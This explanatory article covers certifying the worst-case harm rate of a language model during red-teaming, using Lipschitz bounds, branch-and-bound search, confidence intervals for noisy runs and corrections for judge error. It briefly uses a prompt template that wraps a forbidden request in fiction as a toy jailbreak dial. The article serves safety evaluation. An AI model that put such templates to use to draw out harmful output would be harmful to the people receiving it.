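# Finding worst-case inputs of machine learning models from noisy evaluations with certified coverage

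## What would it mean to certify a model's worst-case input?

Red-teaming tests an AI system by attacking it. Testers, who may be people or programs, write inputs that might draw harmful output from the system, run them and score the results. They often report an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that worked. This process gives a score for each input they ran. Certifying the worst case is harder because it requires computing a limit on how harmful the system can be on any input in a stated space, including inputs nobody ran.

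The mathematics for this comes from global optimisation, the study of how to find a function's highest value over a whole region by evaluating it only at chosen points. In 1972, Piyavskii and Shubert introduced the classic algorithm for doing this with a guarantee. The few attempts to use these tools in red-teaming are recent.

### A template with one dial

In a very simple case, a team has a prompt template that wraps a forbidden request in fiction, and a setting x between 0 and 1 controls how much of the prompt is fiction. At x = 0 the prompt contains only the request, and at x = 1 it is almost all fiction. The input space X is the interval from 0 to 1.

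The template is imaginary, but real systems also have adjustable settings. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested 100 malicious prompts while varying a model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. The average success rate of a single attempt changed little except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts spread out a great deal as the temperature rose. Finding the worst input therefore requires looking at prompts individually.

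An evaluation is one run of the model at one input, scored for harm. Because the model's output is partly random, the same prompt can yield a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next, so a single evaluation reveals little. The quantity of interest is the risk function f, the true probability of harmful output at each input, averaged over the model's randomness:

f(x) = P(the output is harmful, given input x)

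Where outputs differ in severity, f can stand for the expected severity instead. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its "elicitation probability". Each output either shows the behaviour or does not, but the probability can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The paper reports that many queries have small but non-zero probabilities, below 1%, even for jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals) that seem not to work. If the team runs the template 1,000 times at x = 0.5 and gets 110 harmful outputs, its estimate of f(0.5) is 0.11.

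A judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides which outputs count as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the oracle criterion, the verdict that a correct application of the policy would give. Testers want to know the oracle's verdict but only have the judge's. If the judge misses one harmful output in ten and never raises a false alarm, its average score converges to 0.9 times f(x), however many runs the team does. A bound that the team computes from the judge's scores therefore applies to the judged harm rate, and it carries over to f only as far as the judge is right. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, goes further and argues that a harm rate is never a property of the model alone, because it also depends on the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling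 protocol.

### Four goals that sound alike

A team that runs tests along the dial could be after any of four things:

- It may want one harmful input. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, who review testing methods for aircraft, self-driving cars and the like, call this falsification. One counterexample finishes the job.
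- It may want the input with the highest f, the worst case itself. A harmful input at x = 0.2 does not settle this, since x = 0.6 could be far worse.
- It may want a map of the region where f exceeds some threshold t, that is, the set of all x with f(x) > t. An operator who plans to block the dangerous settings and leave the rest open needs the whole map.
- It may want proof that no untested input is worse than the tested ones, or worse by more than a stated margin. Corso and colleagues treat proof of safety under all conditions as a separate subject, formal verification, and leave it out of their survey. For a black box, a system that testers can run but cannot analyse from the inside, they warn that proving the absence of failures may take a prohibitive number of samples, possibly an infinite one.

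Proving that a point is a maximum can take much more work than finding it. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) gives the example of a constant function. Suppose f is 0.05 at every setting of the dial. The first test finds a maximum, because every point is one. But the team doesn't know that f is constant, so it has to test the whole dial finely enough to rule out a higher bump between tests before it can certify that point. A flatter function makes a good candidate for the worst input easier to find but harder to certify.

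Jones and colleagues forecast a similar quantity, worst-query risk, which is the largest elicitation probability among n queries drawn from a given distribution. They predicted it for up to 90,000 queries from test sets of at most 1,000. This is useful to a developer who expects a certain kind of traffic, but it is a maximum over a sample, so an input that the distribution almost never produces hardly affects it, however harmful that input is.

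In practice, too, models that do well in tests can fail verification. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) finds regions of failure in guardrail classifiers, the filters that flag harmful prompts, even when those classifiers have a strong record in empirical tests. It locates these regions through mathematical analysis, without constructing any adversarial prompts.

### Why a search cannot settle the question by itself

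Say the team tests the settings 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and runs each one so many times that it knows f there almost exactly. The harm rates are 2%, 5%, 11%, 8% and 3%. The maximum of f over the whole dial is then at least 11%, for the simple reason that f reaches 11% somewhere. For any tested inputs x₁, …, xₙ,

max f(x) over X ≥ the largest of f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)

Successful attacks can raise the lower bound on the maximum, but no number of them produces an upper bound. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) search for weaknesses in models that score steps of reasoning, and they report that the worst attack found in a category is only a lower bound on how bad that category gets. A search that finds nothing leaves the lower bound near zero, which proves nothing about the maximum because a probability is always at least zero.

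If the tests are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a clean result can still be evidence about the average harm rate under that distribution. Kaur's figures for 520 clean prompts imply that the odds should shift in favor of the lower rate by a factor of about 14 when comparing harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, but by only about 1.3 when comparing 0.1% and 0.05%. Clean results are therefore informative about the rate, at least where harm is common enough for its absence to be surprising, but they don't establish how harmful the worst input is.

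Could a cleverer team extract an upper bound from its five results, or from five million? Without some assumption that links tested inputs to untested ones, it could not, and the argument takes two lines:

1. Pick any untested input z, and let g be the function that equals f everywhere except at z, where g(z) = 1.
2. The function g agrees with f on every test and has maximum 1, so no upper bound below 1 can follow from the tests.

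The bound of 1 is true of any probability and needs no testing at all.

The problem remains even if real harm rates are continuous and never jump at isolated points. Instead of jumping at a single point, g can climb to 1 and fall back within an interval narrow enough to fit between two neighbouring tests, and it will still agree with all the data. Choosing the test points at random does not solve the problem either, because a thousand settings drawn uniformly miss a spike of width 0.00001 about 99% of the time. Text is discrete, so a team could in principle run every prompt of a given length. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens, and the same argument applies if even one is left untested.

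Specialists in optimisation have long accepted this. Törn writes in *Global Optimization* that, without extra information about the function, nobody can judge the quality of a solution after a given number of evaluations, and any stopping rule is more or less a rule of thumb.

### The assumption, and two kinds of certificate

The extra information that most of this work relies on is a limit on how steeply f can change. To state it, one first needs a distance between inputs, a number d(x, y) that is zero only when x and y are the same input, does not depend on their order, and never gets shorter by way of a detour through a third input. On the dial the obvious choice is

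d(x, y) = |x − y|

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance travelled. The multiple is the Lipschitz constant L:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) for all x and y in X

With L = 0.5, moving the dial by 0.1 can change the harm rate by at most five percentage points. If 0.5 is valid, any larger number is also valid but less informative. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz assume the tester knows some valid L, and note that the smallest valid one is rarely known exactly in practice.

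The tester must know a numerical value for the Lipschitz constant L. *Certified Multi-Fidelity Zeroth-order Optimization* (de Montbrun and Gerchinovitz, 2023), which studies inexact evaluations, explains that if f is Lipschitz but L could be anything, no number of evaluations can give a finite certificate, because an arbitrarily steep bump, like the narrow spike described earlier, could sit in a region with no evaluations. A known L rules this out because a spike of a given height must then have a certain minimum width.

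How much a set of tests can exclude depends on the gaps between them. The covering radius r is the largest distance from any input in the space to its nearest tested input:

r = max over x in X of [ min over i of d(x, xᵢ) ]

For the five tests on the dial, r = 0.1, and the settings at this distance from the nearest test are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

Two kinds of guarantee are then available. An error certificate is a computed upper limit, written ξ, on how far the worst input found so far falls short of the true worst input. If x̂ is the input that the tester puts forward as the worst, then

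max f(x) over X − f(x̂) ≤ ξ

Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz require this inequality to hold for every function with Lipschitz constant L, not only for typical ones. This requirement distinguishes a certificate from an estimate.

A coverage certificate is a guarantee that no input in the stated space, tested or not, exceeds a stated level of risk t:

f(x) ≤ t for every x in X

Shihab and Afrin prove a simple version. If every tested input has risk at most ε, then every input has risk at most ε + L · r, because every input is within r of a tested one. On the dial, with L = 0.5, this gives 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.16. So if 0.5 is a valid value for L, no setting of the template produces harmful output more than 16% of the time. The error certificate for the setting x = 0.5 is 0.16 − 0.11 = 0.05.

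When the team knows f(x̂), it can convert either certificate into the other by adding or subtracting that value, but the two are useful for different decisions. Suppose a search finds an input with a harm rate of 90% and certifies that this is within one percentage point of the worst case. The error certificate is excellent even though the model is terrible. A regulator deciding whether the model is acceptable will look at t, while a red team deciding whether to stop searching will look at ξ.

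### Nuclear criticality

Engineers wanted guarantees of this sort before anyone sought them for chatbots. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz use an example from nuclear safety, where engineers monitor the neutron multiplication factor, or k-effective. *Quantifying uncertainties on excursion sets under a Gaussian random field prior* (2015) describes it as the number of neutrons produced by a collision with one neutron. At 1.0, the system is critical and an uncontrolled chain reaction can occur.

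The underlying case is a plutonium storage facility that Azzimonti, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Design of Experiments for Conservative Estimation of Excursion Sets*, took from the French nuclear safety institute IRSN. The two inputs are the density of the fissile material and the thickness of the water, and f is k-effective. Each evaluation is one run of a computationally demanding simulator, whose output is noisy because it uses random sampling. For safety, the threshold is 0.92, well below the critical point. From 75 evaluations, Azzimonti and colleagues mapped the region of safe configurations. They deliberately kept their estimate small, so that under their statistical model of f it would lie wholly inside the true safe region with 95% probability, because calling an unsafe configuration safe is a much worse mistake than the reverse.

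A safety authority may instead want an assurance about the single worst configuration. Suppose the highest k-effective found by a search over the two dials is 0.90. This is only a lower bound on the worst case, because the search may have missed a configuration at 1.05. If a certificate also shows that the search's error is at most 0.01, then no configuration in the range exceeds 0.91, which is below the threshold. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz want the certificate because a bound on the optimisation error also bounds the worst-case k-effective, and authorities may require such a bound.

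Without a certificate, engineers have to rely on rules of thumb of the kind Törn had in mind. In *Sequential Design of Mixture Experiments with an Empirically Determined Input Domain*, Bachoc, Barthe and colleagues (2020) searched for the most dangerous credible profile of a spent fuel rod, at roughly 15 minutes per simulation. They first built an input space of credible profiles from records of 3,158 real rods. A worst case is always defined over some such space, and a profile outside it gets no guarantee. Their search method typically stops when the budget runs out or when the model of the function predicts little further improvement, and neither guarantees a limit on what the search has missed. With an error certificate, an engineer can instead stop once ξ falls below the margin that the application can tolerate.

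## How does a smoothness bound rule out inputs that were never tested?

The 16% ceiling on the dial was calculated from only the highest reading and the covering radius, so the same limit applied to a setting next to the 2% reading as to one next to the 11% reading. Using all five readings gives a lower ceiling and also shows which settings cannot be the worst. Suppose for now that every test returns f(x) without noise.

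### The upper envelope

Take one tested input xᵢ. The Lipschitz condition limits f at every other input x:

f(x) ≤ f(xᵢ) + L · d(x, xᵢ)

Drawn over the dial, the right-hand side is a V with its point at the reading, and f cannot rise above either arm. Every tested input has its own V. Since f lies on or below all of them, at each x it lies on or below the lowest:

u(x) = min over i of [ f(xᵢ) + L · d(x, xᵢ) ]

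This function u is the upper envelope. In two or more dimensions the Vs become cones, but the formula stays the same.

Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization*, describe the envelope as the best upper bound that the available information allows. The reason is short. No V changes by more than L times the distance travelled, so their minimum doesn't either, and u equals f at every tested input. The envelope is therefore itself a function with Lipschitz constant L that fits all the data. Nobody can prove a lower bound than u at any input, because f might be u. (When f is a probability, the team can also cap u at 1.)

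Between two neighbouring tests a and b on a line, the arms of the two Vs cross at a peak of height

(f(a) + f(b)) / 2 + L · (b − a) / 2

For the dial with L = 0.5, the peak between 0.5 and 0.7 is at x = 0.57 and has height (0.11 + 0.08)/2 + 0.5 × 0.2/2 = 0.145. The other three peaks reach 0.085, 0.13 and 0.105, and the envelope is lower still at the two ends of the dial. So no setting produces harmful output more than 14.5% of the time, and the error certificate for x = 0.5 falls from 0.05 to 0.035 without any new tests.

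The envelope also eliminates settings. Since f reaches 0.11 at x = 0.5, any setting where u is below 0.11 cannot be the worst one. This excludes all settings below 0.42 or above 0.64. The active set is the remaining part of the space, which might still contain the maximum. After five tests, it covers 22% of the dial.

### Testing at the highest peak

The Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm chooses each new test by looking at the envelope:

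1. Compute u from all the readings so far.
2. Put forward the input with the highest reading as the worst one found. The error certificate is the maximum of u minus that reading.
3. If the certificate is small enough, stop. Otherwise test the input where u is highest and go back to step 1.

The next test on the dial is at x = 0.57. If it returns 0.09, the tall peak splits into two lower ones of height 0.1175, the highest point of the envelope becomes the 0.13 peak at x = 0.46, and the certificate falls from 0.035 to 0.02. If it returns 0.14 instead, the best value found rises to 0.14 and the ceiling drops to 0.1425, leaving a certificate of 0.0025. Either result helps, because the envelope is high only where f is high or where tests are sparse.

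The algorithm also runs few tests in harmless regions, because its tests can be close together only where f is near its maximum. Bouttier and colleagues prove that if a tested input xᵢ has a value more than Δ below max f, every later test is more than Δ/L away from xᵢ. Each new test goes where u is highest, so u is at least max f there. But at distance s from xᵢ, u is at most f(xᵢ) + L · s, so L · s must be greater than Δ.

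Knowing L makes this possible. The survey *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) notes that a method with access to L need not generate points densely over the whole domain, but that overestimating L can slow such methods considerably.

Step 3 is the difficult one in several dimensions, because the algorithm has to maximise another function, u, over the whole space to choose each test of f. On a line this is easy, since u has one peak between each pair of neighbouring tested points and a formula gives its height. With two dials, a peak inside the space generally sits where at least three cones meet, and with d dials, where at least d + 1 meet. Bouttier and colleagues relate the task to computing a Voronoi diagram, which divides a space into regions according to which tested point is nearest. The computation required grows exponentially with the dimension. In their work on error certificates,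 Bachoc and colleagues report that the running time after n evaluations is believed to grow as n raised to a power proportional to d.

Some versions divide the space into boxes and test the corners. But a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, as the tutorial *Derivative-Free Global Optimization Algorithms* (2019) points out, so a single box in 20 dimensions has more than a million.

Bouttier and colleagues still recommend the original algorithm when there are only a few inputs, or when each evaluation takes so long that the time spent on geometry hardly matters.

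### Splitting cells

A cheaper method gives up the exact envelope for a cruder bound that takes one addition to compute. It is a form of branch-and-bound, the general technique of splitting a space into pieces, bounding the function on each piece and discarding pieces that cannot contain the answer. Bachoc and colleagues start from an algorithm called DOO (deterministic optimistic optimisation), which they credit to Perevozchikov (1990) and Munos (2011), and add an error certificate to it. The certified version works as follows:

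1. Partition the input space into cells and test the centre c of each one.
2. Give each cell the bound B = f(c) + L · r, where r is the cell's radius, the largest distance from its centre to any point in it.
3. Drop every cell whose bound is below the best value found so far.
4. Report the highest remaining bound minus the best value found. This is the error certificate ξ.
5. If ξ is still too large, split the cell with the highest bound into smaller cells, test their centres and return to step 2.

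Step 3 is an addition to the algorithm of Bachoc and colleagues, which removes a cell only after splitting it. Dropping cells saves memory without changing the course of the search. The highest bound is never below the best value found, so the search would never split a cell whose bound is below that value.

The certificate is valid at every stage, and the proof takes four lines. Let x* be an input where f is highest.

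1. The search never drops the cell that contains x*. A cell goes only if its bound, and therefore f everywhere in it, is below a value that f has already reached somewhere else.
2. So x* lies in some remaining cell, with centre c and radius r. By the Lipschitz condition, f(x*) ≤ f(c) + L · d(c, x*) ≤ f(c) + L · r.
3. The right-hand side is that cell's bound, which is at most the highest bound among the remaining cells. So the highest bound is at least max f.
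4. Subtracting the best value found from both sides gives max f − f(x̂) ≤ ξ, where x̂ is the input with the highest reading.

The highest bound is also a coverage certificate, because no input in the space can exceed it.

If the program keeps the cells in a heap, a data structure that always has the largest item at the top, its running time after n evaluations is of order n log n, which grows only slightly faster than n. Splitting a cell takes more evaluations in higher dimensions, because halving every side of a d-dimensional cell produces 2ᵈ smaller cells, each with a centre to test.

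### An example with four cells

Suppose the input space is again the interval from 0 to 1, but with a new function and L = 1. The team cuts the interval into four equal cells of radius 0.125 and tests their centres.

| Cell | Centre | Reading | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.22 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.45 | 0.575 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.875 | 0.30 | 0.425 |

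The best value found is 0.45. Three of the cells have bounds below it, so after four tests the team can drop those cells, which make up three quarters of the input space. The maximum occurs at an input between 0.5 and 0.75, its value is between 0.45 and 0.575, and the certificate is 0.125.

The team splits the remaining cell in half and tests the two new centres. The measured value is 0.40 at 0.5625 and 0.47 at 0.6875. Both new cells have radius 0.0625, so their upper bounds are 0.4625 and 0.5325. The best value found is now 0.47, which exceeds 0.4625, so the team can eliminate the cell from 0.5 to 0.625. After six tests, the maximum is between 0.47 and 0.5325, the worst input lies between 0.625 and 0.75, and the certificate is 0.0625.

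The pseudocode in Bachoc and colleagues' paper has no dropping step and differs from this procedure in two other ways. First, it takes the certificate from the cell it most recently chose to split, so right after the split it would report 0.575 − 0.47 = 0.105, and it would reach 0.0625 only in the next round. Second, it multiplies L by an upper limit on the cell's diameter, the largest distance between any two of its points, whereas the proof above needs only the radius. On a line the diameter is twice the radius. With diameters, the four original bounds would be 0.35, 0.47, 0.70 and 0.55, the team could drop only the cell from 0 to 0.25, and the certificate would be 0.25. Doubling L to 2 while keeping the radii would have the same effect, so overestimating L can greatly weaken the certificate.

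Cells give the team looser bounds than the envelope would, because each cell's bound uses only one reading. The bound of 0.575, for example, allows for a maximum at x = 0.75, but f cannot exceed 0.425 there, given the reading of 0.30 at 0.875. After the first four readings, the envelope's highest peak is 0.50, at x = 0.675, so its certificate is 0.05, compared with 0.125 for the cells. After all six, the envelope's ceiling is about 0.491, and the worst input must lie between 0.645 and 0.705. Bouttier and colleagues conjecture that methods with simplified bounds need more evaluations than Piyavskii-Shubert by a non-negligible constant factor, and they cite low-dimensional experiments in support.

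### How much smoothness the proof needs

The proof that the certificate is valid compares the centre of a cell with only one other input, the maximiser x*. It never compares two ordinary inputs with each other. A weaker condition than Lipschitz continuity is therefore enough:

f(x) ≥ f(x*) − L · d(x, x*) for every x in X

This is Lipschitz continuity around a maximiser. It only requires f to fall from its maximum no faster than L allows. Bouttier and colleagues show how weak this condition is with a function that satisfies it but is discontinuous everywhere except at its maximiser. If f has several maximisers, only one has to satisfy the condition. De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz note that their results for a certified algorithm that handles inexact evaluations also hold under this condition.

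Under the weaker condition, the error certificate remains valid, and so does the ceiling on the whole space, since no input exceeds f(x*) and the highest bound is at least f(x*). The bounds on individual cells may fail. In the example, f could have its maximum of 0.475 at x = 0.68 and also jump to 0.46 at x = 0.2, inside a cell with a bound of 0.225. This function agrees with all six readings and satisfies the weaker condition with L = 1. The ceiling of 0.5325 still holds, but an operator who blocked only the cells with bounds above 0.3 would miss x = 0.2. A dropped cell could contain an input that ties with the worst one, but never one that is worse. The weaker condition is therefore enough for a team that only wants the worst case, but mapping the dangerous region requires the full Lipschitz condition.

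The weaker condition still excludes a narrow spike at the maximum. If f is 0.9 at its worst input and 0.1 at an input 0.01 away, L must be at least 80.

### DIRECT, or searching without L

Every bound so far needs a number for L, and finding a valid one is a problem of its own. DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles", is a widely used algorithm that Jones and colleagues developed in 1993 for cases where no such number is available. It splits the space into cells and tests their centres, as DOO does. But where DOO ranks the cells by f(c) + L · r for one fixed L, DIRECT considers every possible slope K at once. It splits a cell j if there is some K > 0 for which

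f(cⱼ) + K · rⱼ ≥ f(cᵢ) + K · rᵢ for every cell i

At that K, the cell's bound must also exceed the best value found by at least a small margin, so that the search doesn't waste tests on tiny cells that could bring almost no improvement. A small K favours cells with high readings, and a large K favours big, barely explored cells. DIRECT splits the winners for all values of K in the same round, so it refines its best candidates while still exploring elsewhere.

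The five cells at the end of the example show how DIRECT differs from a search with a known L. (DIRECT would have cut the cells into thirds instead, so that the old centre remains the centre of the middle piece and needs no second test.) The cell from 0.625 to 0.75, with a reading of 0.47 and a radius of 0.0625, has the highest bound for every K below 2.72. Above 2.72, the cell from 0.75 to 1 has the highest bound, with a reading of 0.30 and a radius of 0.125, so DIRECT would split both. The certified search had already dropped the cell from 0.75 to 1, because with L = 1 nothing in it can exceed 0.425, but without L there is no basis for dropping any cell.

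Each round of DIRECT splits at least one of the largest cells, so the largest cell size shrinks towards zero and the tested points eventually come arbitrarily close to every input. *Derivative-free optimization methods* explains that the search will therefore identify the global optimum even when f is not smooth, provided f is continuous near that optimum. But this guarantee puts no limit on the number of tests needed, and after any finite number the team has a lower bound on the maximum but no upper bound.

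No rule for choosing which inputs to test can fix this, because without a known L there could always be a spike narrow enough to fit between the tested inputs. De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz list DIRECT among the methods that adapt to unknown smoothness, and they describe this ability as in some sense incompatible with issuing certificates.

Supplying L makes a certificate possible again. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses DIRECT to optimise models of random systems whose transition probabilities depend on adjustable parameters. The search runs without a Lipschitz constant, but the paper's bound on the gap between DIRECT's answer and the true optimum rests on an explicit Lipschitz assumption and depends on the diameters of the cells. When DIRECT runs on a fitted approximation instead of the function itself, the bound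 gains a term for the approximation error and needs a further assumption about where the approximation is accurate.

A team can do the same with any finished search if it has kept the cells and their readings. It picks a value of L it can defend, computes f(c) + L · r for each cell and takes the highest result as the ceiling. For the five cells in the example, L = 1 gives a ceiling of 0.5325. L = 3 gives 0.675, from the cell between 0.75 and 1, which the team had dropped when it assumed L = 1. The certificate more than triples, from 0.0625 to 0.205, with the same six readings.

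## What changes when every evaluation is a noisy estimate?

The search methods so far assumed that a test at x returns f(x) exactly. With a language model, the team has only an average over repeated runs, which can be too high or too low at any tested input. A dangerous cell may therefore look safe by chance, and the highest estimate may exceed the true maximum of f.

### What repetition averages out

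The average verdict at an input can differ from f(x) for several reasons. The model samples its words, so 100 runs at a true harm rate of 10% might produce 7 harmful outputs or 14. If the judge is a language model, it may sample too, so it might flag an output on one call and pass it on the next. A judge can also make the same mistake every time, for instance by flagging any answer that names a poison.

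Repetition averages out the randomness of the model and of the judge, as long as every run draws a new output and a new verdict. Runs with a fixed random seed, or responses that a server has stored, only repeat old evidence. New outputs are also worth more than new verdicts on old ones. If the judge flags output y with probability q(y), the average over m outputs with j verdicts each has variance

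Var(q)/m + E[q(1 − q)]/(m · j)

Extra verdicts shrink only the second term, while extra outputs shrink both.

Repeating evaluations does not correct consistent judge error, because the average converges to the judged harm rate, g(x). Chouldechova and colleagues call sampling variation a problem of reliability and systematic mismeasurement a problem of validity, and stress that confidence intervals address only reliability. We assume for now that the judge is right on average, so that g = f.

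### From a number of runs to a confidence radius

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the average of m independent scores differs from its true mean by more than a given amount. It requires only that each score lie between 0 and 1. Let y be one score at an input, f the true mean there, and p̂ the average of m scores.

1. Because y lies between 0 and 1, the expected value of e^(λ(y − f)) is at most e^(λ²/8) for every number λ. This is Hoeffding's lemma.
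2. The runs are independent, so these factors multiply, and the expected value of e^(λm(p̂ − f)) is at most e^(mλ²/8).
3. A positive quantity with mean M exceeds a level K with probability at most M/K. The probability that p̂ is too high by w or more is therefore at most e^(mλ²/8 − λmw).
4. The choice λ = 4w makes this bound smallest, and it becomes e^(−2mw²). The same argument covers an average that is too low, which doubles the total.

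So the average misses f by w or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mw²). Setting this equal to an acceptable error probability δ and solving for w gives the confidence radius:

w = √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

Halving w takes four times as many runs.

A certificate uses the estimates at all tested inputs, and one bad estimate can ruin it. The union bound handles this: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. With n tested inputs, the team gives each one an error probability of δ/n, and the radius becomes

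w = √( ln(2n/δ) / (2m) )

The width of each interval depends on the number of tested inputs only through a logarithm. With δ = 0.05, increasing that number from 4 to 4,000 widens each interval by about 54%.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that a score between 0 and 1 can have, so its limits are looser than necessary when harm is rare. If 1,000 runs at one input produce no harmful output, Hoeffding's one-sided 95% upper limit on f at that input is 3.9%. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) limit is 0.3%.

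### The noisy envelope

The upper envelope from the noiseless case needs one extra term. At each tested input, the team replaces the unknown f(xᵢ) with the top of its interval:

u(x) = min over i of [ p̂ᵢ + wᵢ + L · d(x, xᵢ) ]

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Pruning for Stochastic Lipschitz Optimization*, prove in two steps that this works. First, if all the intervals hold, f(xᵢ) is at most p̂ᵢ + wᵢ. Second, the Lipschitz condition then limits f(x) to p̂ᵢ + wᵢ + L · d(x, xᵢ) for every i. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the envelope lies on or above f at every input simultaneously. The union bound includes only the tested inputs, but the guarantee also covers the infinitely many untested ones because the Lipschitz condition extends the bounds to them.

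The error certificate and the active set must also use the best guaranteed value, which is the largest of the lower limits p̂ᵢ − wᵢ, in place of the best value found.

The team should report the input with the largest lower limit as the worst, even if another input has a higher reading. With four tested inputs and δ = 0.05, a reading of 0.50 after 10 runs guarantees nothing, because its radius is also about 0.50. A reading of 0.45 after 1,000 runs has a lower limit of 0.40.

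### The four cells again

In the earlier example, the team cut the interval from 0 to 1 into four cells of radius 0.125, with L = 1. Suppose the averages at the four centres equal the earlier readings. Splitting a total error probability of 0.05 equally gives each centre 0.0125. The confidence radius is then 0.159 with 100 runs per centre and 0.050 with 1,000. Each cell's bound is now its average plus the confidence radius plus 0.125.

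| Cell | Average | Bound without noise | Bound with 100 runs | Bound with 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.384 | 0.275 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.395 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.575 | 0.734 | 0.625 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.425 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Best guaranteed value | | 0.450 | 0.291 | 0.400 |

With 100 runs per centre, every bound exceeds 0.291, so the team cannot drop any cells, and the certificate is 0.444. With 1,000 runs per centre, it can drop the two cells below 0.5, although the bound of 0.395 is only narrowly below the threshold, and the certificate falls to about 0.226. This is still worse than the result from four exact readings, which eliminated three cells and gave a certificate of 0.125. The exact envelope again does better than the cells, giving a certificate of 0.151 from the same 4,000 noisy runs.

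### Matching the number of runs to the size of the cell

In this example the certificate is L · r + 2w, where r is the radius of the cell. The statistical error w counts twice because it raises the ceiling and lowers the best guaranteed value. If the team made 100,000 runs at each centre, w would fall to 0.005 and the certificate to 0.135, but more runs could not bring it below 0.125 without smaller cells. Shrinking the cells with too few runs is just as wasteful, since 100 runs per centre would leave a certificate of at least 0.319 however small the cells were.

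de Montbrun and Gerchinovitz therefore set the statistical error equal to L times the size of the cell. Greater accuracy would cost much more and gain little, because the cell's bound may already overstate f by about L times its size. Each time the search halves a cell, the matching error halves as well, and the number of runs roughly quadruples. Big cells get a quick look, and only promising small ones get a careful measurement.

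A search of this kind doesn't know in advance how many cells it will test, so it can't give each one δ/n. De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz solve this with unequal shares. If every split produces K pieces, a cell that results from h successive splits receives

δ / ( (h + 1)(h + 2) · Kʰ )

There are Kʰ such cells, so the probability that any of their intervals fails is at most δ/((h + 1)(h + 2)). Over all depths, these bounds are δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on, which add up to δ. The intervals therefore hold for every cell the search could test, with probability at least 1 − δ.

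For a search that halves its cells, with L = 1 and δ = 0.05, this rule requires 242 runs in each cell of radius 0.125, 1,122 at radius 0.0625 and 5,050 at radius 0.03125. (De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz measure cells by their diameters, and these figures use radii, as in the example.)

### The highest reading is too high

Suppose a red team tests 1,000 prompts, each with a true harm rate of 0.10, and runs each one 100 times. The highest of the 1,000 averages will usually be about 0.20 or 0.21, purely by luck. A textbook 95% interval around an average of 0.21 would run from about 0.13 to 0.29 and exclude the true rate, because that interval is meant for a prompt chosen before seeing the data.

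The union bound protects the certificate against this. With 1,000 prompts and 100 runs each, the Hoeffding radius is 0.23, so the best guaranteed value is zero, which is correct but useless. It is better to rerun the winning prompt and discard the runs used to select it. Another 1,000 runs would give that prompt an average near 0.10, with a 95% radius of 0.043.

Reported attack success rates can be inflated in a similar way. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish one-shot rates from top-1 rates, which count only the best-scoring of many sampled responses. For a prompt with f = 0.01, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time. Both rates can be useful, but only the one-shot rate estimates f.

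### Stopping when the result looks good

A Hoeffding interval is valid for a number of runs fixed in advance. A team that recomputes it after every run and stops as soon as the upper limit falls below the level it hopes to certify has many opportunities to be misled by chance. If the team keeps checking indefinitely, the interval will exclude the true rate at some point with probability 1, for any rate strictly between 0 and 1.

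Teams that want to watch the data need a time-uniform interval, one that holds after every run simultaneously. The union bound can produce one by giving the check after run m an error probability of δ/(m(m + 1)). These amounts also add up to δ, and the radius after m runs is

w = √( ln(2m(m + 1)/δ) / (2m) )

With n tested inputs, δ/n replaces δ. For the four cells after 1,000 runs each, this radius is 0.097, nearly twice the fixed interval's 0.050. The team can now drop only the first cell, and the team's certificate rises from 0.226 to 0.319.

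A team that sets a total budget of T runs beforehand can do slightly better. Shihab and colleagues use a radius that holds at every round up to T. For scores between 0 and 1, the logarithm in the radius becomes ln(2nT/δ). With a budget of 4,000 runs, the radius is 0.082 and the certificate is 0.289. Tighter time-uniform intervals exist. A team can also avoid needing such intervals by fixing the number of runs in each cell before starting on it, as the matching rule does. It can then stop the whole search after any cell.

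### When the judge is wrong

Suppose the judge flags a harmless output with probability FPR (the false-positive rate) and misses a harmful one with probability FNR (the false-negative rate). The judged harm rate is then

g = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) · f

and solving for f gives the correction

f = (g − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

Rogan and Gladen published a formula in 1978 that corrects an observed rate for a test's false positives and false negatives. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it for a model's failure rate and adds the condition that the judge does better than random guessing, which keeps the formula's denominator positive.

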